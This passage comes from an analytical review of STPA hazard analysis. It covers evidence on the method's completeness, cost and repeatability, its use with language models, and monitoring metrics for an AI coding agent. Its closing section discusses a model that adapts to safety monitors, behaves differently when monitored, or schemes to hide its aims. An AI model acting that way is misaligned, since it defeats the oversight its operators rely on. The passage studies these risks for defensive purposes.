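| A-1: Time before harm | Standing exceptions to the agent's permissions | Any new access to a live system | CC-1 and its deadline |
| A-2: Time to stop | Slowest stop in the past month | 30 seconds | CC-1 and its deadline |
| A-4: The monitor recognises every criterion | Planted sessions that raise no alert | One | M-1, and M-2 and M-3, which depend on it |
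| A-5: Alerts rarely overlap | Slowest decision in the past month | 4 minutes | M-2 and CSC-2 |

The warning levels for stops and decisions are below the limits of 35 seconds and five minutes, so the team has time to act before it breaks a constraint.

Regulators may want to see such figures too, but some would help an attacker. Carlucci and colleagues propose that companies publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence.

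Some of these measurements can look good even when the monitor is missing dangerous sessions. A missed session produces no alert to answer, so it doesn't affect the recorded decision times. Fewer alerts could mean that the agent is behaving better or that the monitor is catching less. To find out which, the company has to keep planting test sessions and have people read a random sample of the real sessions that raised no alert.

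## How complete and repeatable are the resulting mitigations?

A well-organized record can still leave out a hazard. Leveson and Thomas claim that in many comparisons, STPA found every cause of accidents that older methods found, as well as many more, and took much less time and money. For details, they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops. Other evidence suggests that STPA often finds more than older methods, but not that it finds everything they do.

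### Comparisons with older methods

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with fault trees and with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists how each component could fail and what would follow. The participants were 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, most with little experience of safety analysis. They worked in three groups of seven, and each group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or the aircraft collision avoidance system TCAS. For each method, they had two hours of training and two hours to write software safety requirements.

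| Average result | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements written | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

STPA produced significantly more requirements than either of the other methods, but it also took significantly longer. It still produced about 10% more requirements per minute than FMEA. The students rated the three methods as about equally easy to understand and use.

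The second row is evidence against the handbook's claim. Its percentages are shares of the types that the methods covered together, so STPA missed 30% on average, and at least some of those types probably came up only with an older method. The first row is inconclusive because its shares add up to 100%, which means that either no two methods produced the same requirement or the researchers counted duplicates more than once.

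The experiment also had only nine group reports, and it measured the number and variety of requirements rather than their importance. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner acknowledge that its student participants may not represent professionals.

A later study involving professionals compared STPA with HAZOP, the usual method in the chemical industry, in which a team looks for deviations such as "no flow" in each part of a plant. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons of the two methods exist, and calls this 2022 study of a fertiliser plant, by Jamal and colleagues, the best of them. Before the plant opened, an expert HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but missed the need to cut off a gas supply when one of the units shut down. This omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team then analysed the same design without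 knowing about the fire, and found the cause and the remedy with less than half as many people and less than half the time.

This is good evidence that STPA can find what experts using another method overlook. But the researchers studied a plant where HAZOP had already missed something, so HAZOP could not have done better on that fire. In a fairer test, researchers would choose the plants before anyone knew what the first analysis had missed. Leveson's summary also lists what HAZOP missed but doesn't report whether STPA missed anything that HAZOP found.

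*Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and Hulme) compared STPA with three other systems-based methods on a hypothetical workplace, scoring each against a benchmark analysis. STPA found the largest share of the benchmark's risks and had the second-lowest rate of false alarms. However, a different analyst applied each method, so STPA may have found the most risks because its analyst was the most skilled.

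### Evidence from AI systems

Research on AI has mostly shown that analysts can apply STPA, not that it finds more than the alternatives. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried it on three systems: a linear model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement learning system that sets insulin doses, and text-to-image models that artists use for storyboards. The steps of STPA still applied, but the researchers had to adapt them to models that are hard to interpret, act on their own or produce complex output. They wrote up the changes as a guideline called PHASE and refined its wording after a pilot study.

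Rismani and colleagues report that the method helped them find hazards that build up from separate problems, consider social causes of harm, trace each harm to someone who could prevent it, and plan for continued monitoring. These conclusions come from their own reflections on the three analyses, which they did not compare with another method or a reference set of correct answers. The information available to them also varied widely. For the sepsis model they had a preliminary meeting and a published article, while for the insulin system they met researchers monthly for eight months.

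Carlucci and colleagues argued against using fault trees, HAZOP and FMEA in their coding agent study, but did not try them. They applied two other systems-based methods, STECA and FRAM, to the same AI company. STECA is used to find gaps in documents that describe how an organisation should run a system, and FRAM to examine how ordinary variations in people's work combine. STECA showed that public documents leave some responsibilities without an owner, STPA drew attention to commands that come too late, and FRAM showed how safeguards can gradually weaken. Using STPA alone would probably have produced a shorter list of problems.

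### Would another analyst find the same hazards?

Results can also depend on who does the analysis, because the analyst has to decide which losses matter, where the system ends and who counts as a controller. Carlucci and colleagues concede that different analysts working from the same documents would plausibly draw different control structures and list different hazards. When human factors researchers had people repeat an STPA, they found only weak to moderate consistency even between attempts by the same person.

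Carlucci and colleagues reply that all qualitative methods of this kind involve such judgements, and that STPA makes them open to review. This is an advantage over an expert's unexplained opinion. A reviewer can see that the late stop command has no link to H-6, for example, and object. But a reviewer is much less likely to notice something that is missing from the analysis altogether. If the analysts forget an outside company that hosts the agent, the table will have no row for that company's commands and no sign that one is missing.

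Analysts can draw different control structures and still arrive at the same mitigations. One group might draw the engineer and the oversight team as two controllers and another might draw them as one, yet both might recommend live alerts. A useful test of repeatability would therefore compare the groups' constraints and mitigations as well as their diagrams.

Having two teams work separately would also give a rough idea of how much both had missed. Suppose one team finds 40 unsafe control actions, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's 40. If it has also found half of all the unsafe actions that exist, the total is:

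40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the teams have found 50 unsafe actions, so about ten remain. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. It assumes that every unsafe action is equally easy to find, but two teams will often miss the same difficult ones, so the number remaining is likely to be higher.

### The cost of an analysis

A second analysis takes a lot of work. Leveson and Thomas report that analyzing remote-controlled factory vehicles took about 300 hours over three weeks. An eight-member team of specialists did the work with a facilitator trained in STPA. They met as a group only twice, for less than three hours each time, and the rest of the time went to individual meetings and the facilitator's own work. The estimate for the Radixact radiotherapy machine is similar, at 200 to 250 person-hours.

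Neither figure shows whether another method would have cost less. In 2026, Leveson wrote that STPA had been cheaper than standard techniques in comparisons from other industries, but that researchers still needed to compare its cost with HAZOP's. The Stuttgart students took longer with STPA, though they were beginners.

The number of results can be a bigger problem than the hours. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, the researchers applied a modified STPA to a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. With help from GPT-4o, they listed 20 kinds of stakeholder, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. They merged the hazards into 50, still five times the handbook's suggested maximum, and designed controllers for only three:

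- **H4:** The app does not personalise its recommendations well.
- **H39:** The app has no central dashboard for monitoring its performance and user feedback.
- **H48:** Users cannot withdraw consent or see their data.

The paper prints four hazards but addresses only three. It leaves out H24, that the app recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions, which is the hazard most likely to get someone hurt. Three hazards were enough for a demonstration, but a company that addressed only the same three would improve its recommendations and still send people out in dangerous weather.

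H39 also describes a missing solution instead of an unsafe state, so inverting it gives only a constraint to build a dashboard. The researchers later found that their first design did not ensure that anyone would look at the dashboard. They added automatic alerts, a process for reducing false alarms and a monthly check on the person responsible.

The researchers found 10 to 15 possible designs for each hazard they explored. At that rate, exploring all 50 hazards would have produced 500 to 750 designs. A small team could not build them all, so it would need a way to choose among them.

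### Ranking without probabilities

Companies often choose which mitigations to implement using a risk matrix, a grid that rates each event by its severity and likelihood. STPA's links to losses help them rate severity but not likelihood.

Leveson, in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), argues that nobody can predict likelihood accurately. Past failure rates come from older systems used in different conditions, and software has no comparable failure rate. Analysts also tend to rate failures one at a time and assume that operators will respond correctly. A helicopter crew might cope without altitude information or without heading information, but not without both in poor visibility. People also tend to judge an event unlikely when they can't easily think of how it could happen.

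Leveson's main example is the Black Hawk helicopter. Its official risk assessment rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable. An STPA found realistic scenarios for every failure that the assessment had dismissed as improbable. In another case, a naval vessel went into service based on its official assessment, although an STPA had identified further dangers. Within two months it collided with a nuclear submarine, and Leveson says the collision sounds like one of the STPA scenarios.

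Leveson calls this evidence anecdotal. It suggests that two official assessments were poor, but it doesn't show that every estimate would be. A team with a limited budget also can't ignore likelihood altogether, because if it gives two equally severe hazards equal priority, it is in effect treating them as equally likely.

For AI, the case for using probabilities depends on the event. Carlucci and colleagues note that the research organisation SaferAI has modelled the risk of AI misuse in cyberattacks, a field with decades of data and a standard way to break an attack into steps. Loss of control has no such breakdown and no catastrophic precedent, and tests of what models are inclined to do are still immature. But a company can count more common events, such as false alerts and late decisions, and use those figures.

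Leveson suggests improving the matrix by rating hazards instead of component failures and by replacing likelihood with the strength of the controls that could prevent each cause. The first change is consistent with the criticism of traditional assessments in *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Gregorian and Yoo, 2021). One possible scale for the strength of controls follows the usual order of preference for mitigations, from eliminating the cause down to detecting it and limiting its effects. Causes that only training and procedures can address come last.

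The scale is easier to apply than a guess about the future, but strength of control can differ from likelihood, since an event with only weak controls may still be very rare. The scale can also mislead if analysts rate controls that nobody has built. A hazard that a simple design change could eliminate would then look unlikely and get low priority, so the change would not be made. To avoid this, a team could give each hazard two ratings, one for the controls already in place and one for the best controls available. A large difference between the two would show where further work could help most.

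In a study of crewed space missions by Leveson and colleagues, experts rated each mitigation's cost and difficulty as low, medium or high, and its effectiveness from 1 to 4. A program combined these ratings with severity in a weighted average and ranked hundreds of mission designs. Leveson criticises risk matrices because their categories only put events in order, so calculations with them are unreliable. The same criticism applies to this average, since a mitigation rated 4 is not necessarily twice as effective as one rated 2.

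It would be simpler not to add the ratings together. For the trail app, a team could rank hazards by severity first, which would put H24 near the top. Among hazards of similar severity, it could use measured frequencies where available, such as how often the app recommends a closed trail in tests, and otherwise the strength of existing controls. It could then compare the costs of different mitigations for the same hazard. This order is only an example, and the team would still have to decide how far down the list to go.

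### Analyses made with language models

Language models can produce a long list of hazards quickly and cheaply. In the trail example, GPT-4o could work through all the losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars. Reviewing the output takes longer, since 1,159 hazards at two minutes each would take nearly 39 hours. Raeisdanaei and colleagues expect language models to reduce safety engineers' workload by automating repetitive work, but the reduction depends on how much output the engineers have to check.

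*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) provides more detailed measurements and presents a tool that creates an empty entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. A language model must fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply, so the model can't skip a type of unsafe action. But the model also drafts the control structure, and a controller missing from that draft gets no entries.

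The researchers applied STPA to the tool itself and derived 29 principles. Of these, 21 govern the analysis, for example by requiring measurable constraints and prohibiting invented safety standards. The other eight govern the machinery around it. They include the audit log and the fixed model version, as well as a rule that blocks the final report while errors remain. The researchers then ran several tests:

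| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, scored from 0 to 2 | The average was 1.03 without any principles, 1.05 with general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 1.85 with the 21 principles |
| Five models analysing the same three physical systems | Between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, depending on the model |
| Four of those models repeating the analyses | The standard deviation was at most 12% of the average number of unsafe actions in 11 of 12 cases |
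| Models analysing the tool itself | A stronger pair of models raised 18 of the 21 principles and all eight of the others, and a weaker pair raised 12 and three |

The first test shows that specific instructions can prevent known problems, such as citing a standard that doesn't exist, but not that the tool finds more real hazards. The same researchers wrote the principles and the scoring rules. Adding the eight principles for the machinery did not measurably change the scores, which the researchers expected because the test covered only written answers.

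The next two tests show that one model can be fairly consistent while different models disagree widely. A model that finds the same 45 unsafe actions every time is repeatable but may miss many others. A list of 183 is not necessarily better, since some entries may be wrong or trivial. Most of the models tested are now old, so the exact numbers matter less than the size of the gap between models.

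The last test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models' instructions already contained all 29 principles. But the models weren't simply repeating them, since the weaker pair raised six of the eight principles for the machinery when its instructions contained none, and only three when they contained all 29. In an earlier run, stronger instructions seemed to improve coverage, but the researchers report that they could not reproduce that result under controlled conditions. Their measure searches for keywords, so longer text tends to score higher.

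They also found that disagreement is hard to measure. When the tool compared analyses by their labels, it reported total disagreement between models that used different names for the same controller. Matching entries by meaning instead of shared words raised measured agreement by 43 to 61 percentage points. Anyone comparing the work of human analysts would face the same difficulty.

Practising safety engineers have not yet scored the tool's analyses, so nobody knows how many important hazards it misses. A company could still use several models to widen its search and examine where they disagree. People who know the system would still need to look for hazards that all the models missed and decide which results matter. The researchers in the trail study warn that developers without safety training may rely too much on the model and produce a more superficial analysis.

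### What emerges only in use

In *STPD*, Harel (2026) argues that STPA depends too heavily on finding hazards and constraints at the design stage. Even a careful team can't foresee every change in how people will use a system. The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so engineers can't examine them all. AI components also change their behaviour, and the people and programs in a system can end up with different models of what is happening.

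One of Harel's examples comes from Kandahar in 2001, where someone replaced the battery in a GPS unit. This reset the unit's stored position from an enemy target's location to the unit's own. The equipment had not malfunctioned, but its state no longer matched what its users intended.

Harel proposes that designers define a limited number of operating scenarios and have the system check, while it runs, that all its parts are using the same one. If they aren't, normal operation stops until they match again. If the system can't determine which scenario applies, it switches to a safe mode that permits only cautious actions.

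The safe mode is the most useful part of this proposal because it can respond to a situation that nobody has described. The rest relies on designers to define the right scenarios in advance. Harel acknowledges that the checks add complexity and are hard to verify. Some systems also have no obvious safe mode, such as a coding agent halfway through changing a live system.

Analysis at the design stage might have caught the problem in the Kandahar case. An analyst could have asked what the unit would display after losing power, and whether the user would notice. STPA covers this as a wrong process model caused by missing feedback, but someone still has to think of the battery as a possible cause.

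Leveson proposes handling changes after the design stage by monitoring the assumptions behind the analysis. In 2014, a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Tests had shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, a liquid used to warm the reactor. The catalyst's composition later changed, but nobody repeated the tests. Leveson argues that a warning sign tied to this assumption, such as any change in the catalyst, could have alerted the company. This works for assumptions that someone has written down, but Harel's case for a cautious default still applies to the others.

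### An AI that adapts to its safeguards

The problem is harder if an AI model changes in response to the safeguards. Unlike a brake, which behaves the same after engineers add a sensor, a model might behave differently if its training rewards whatever a monitor accepts, or if it takes the monitoring into account as it works. A loss scenario written before the company added a safeguard might then no longer describe what the model does, and past tests of the safeguard might no longer predict how well it works.

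STPA can deal with part of this. People adapt to safeguards too, as the factory workers did when they bypassed their scanners. Leveson writes that the method covers deliberate as well as accidental causes of a loss. A constraint such as "the agent must not change live systems without approval" also applies whatever the agent's reasons. The list of scenarios is more likely to go out of date than the constraints, and so are the mitigations that depend on it.

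Monitors have to recognise what is harmful, so they are especially vulnerable to changes in the model's behaviour. If the AI may adapt, this is another reason to prefer eliminating a hazard over detecting it, even if the monitor has worked well so far.

Analysts can also record the assumption that the model doesn't change its behaviour in response to the monitor. The company could then repeat its tests after further training and each change to the monitor. These tests could disprove the assumption but not prove it, because the model might have adapted to the tests as well.

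*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* cites Greenblatt's (2025) argument that AI companies are unlikely to produce safety cases with a high level of assurance, partly because of scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. The paper makes the more modest claim that, even if a company releases a model without such a case, the loss scenarios from STPA could inform its risk assessment better than an unstructured search for hazards would. The paper does not test this, but the scenarios could still help even if the list is incomplete.
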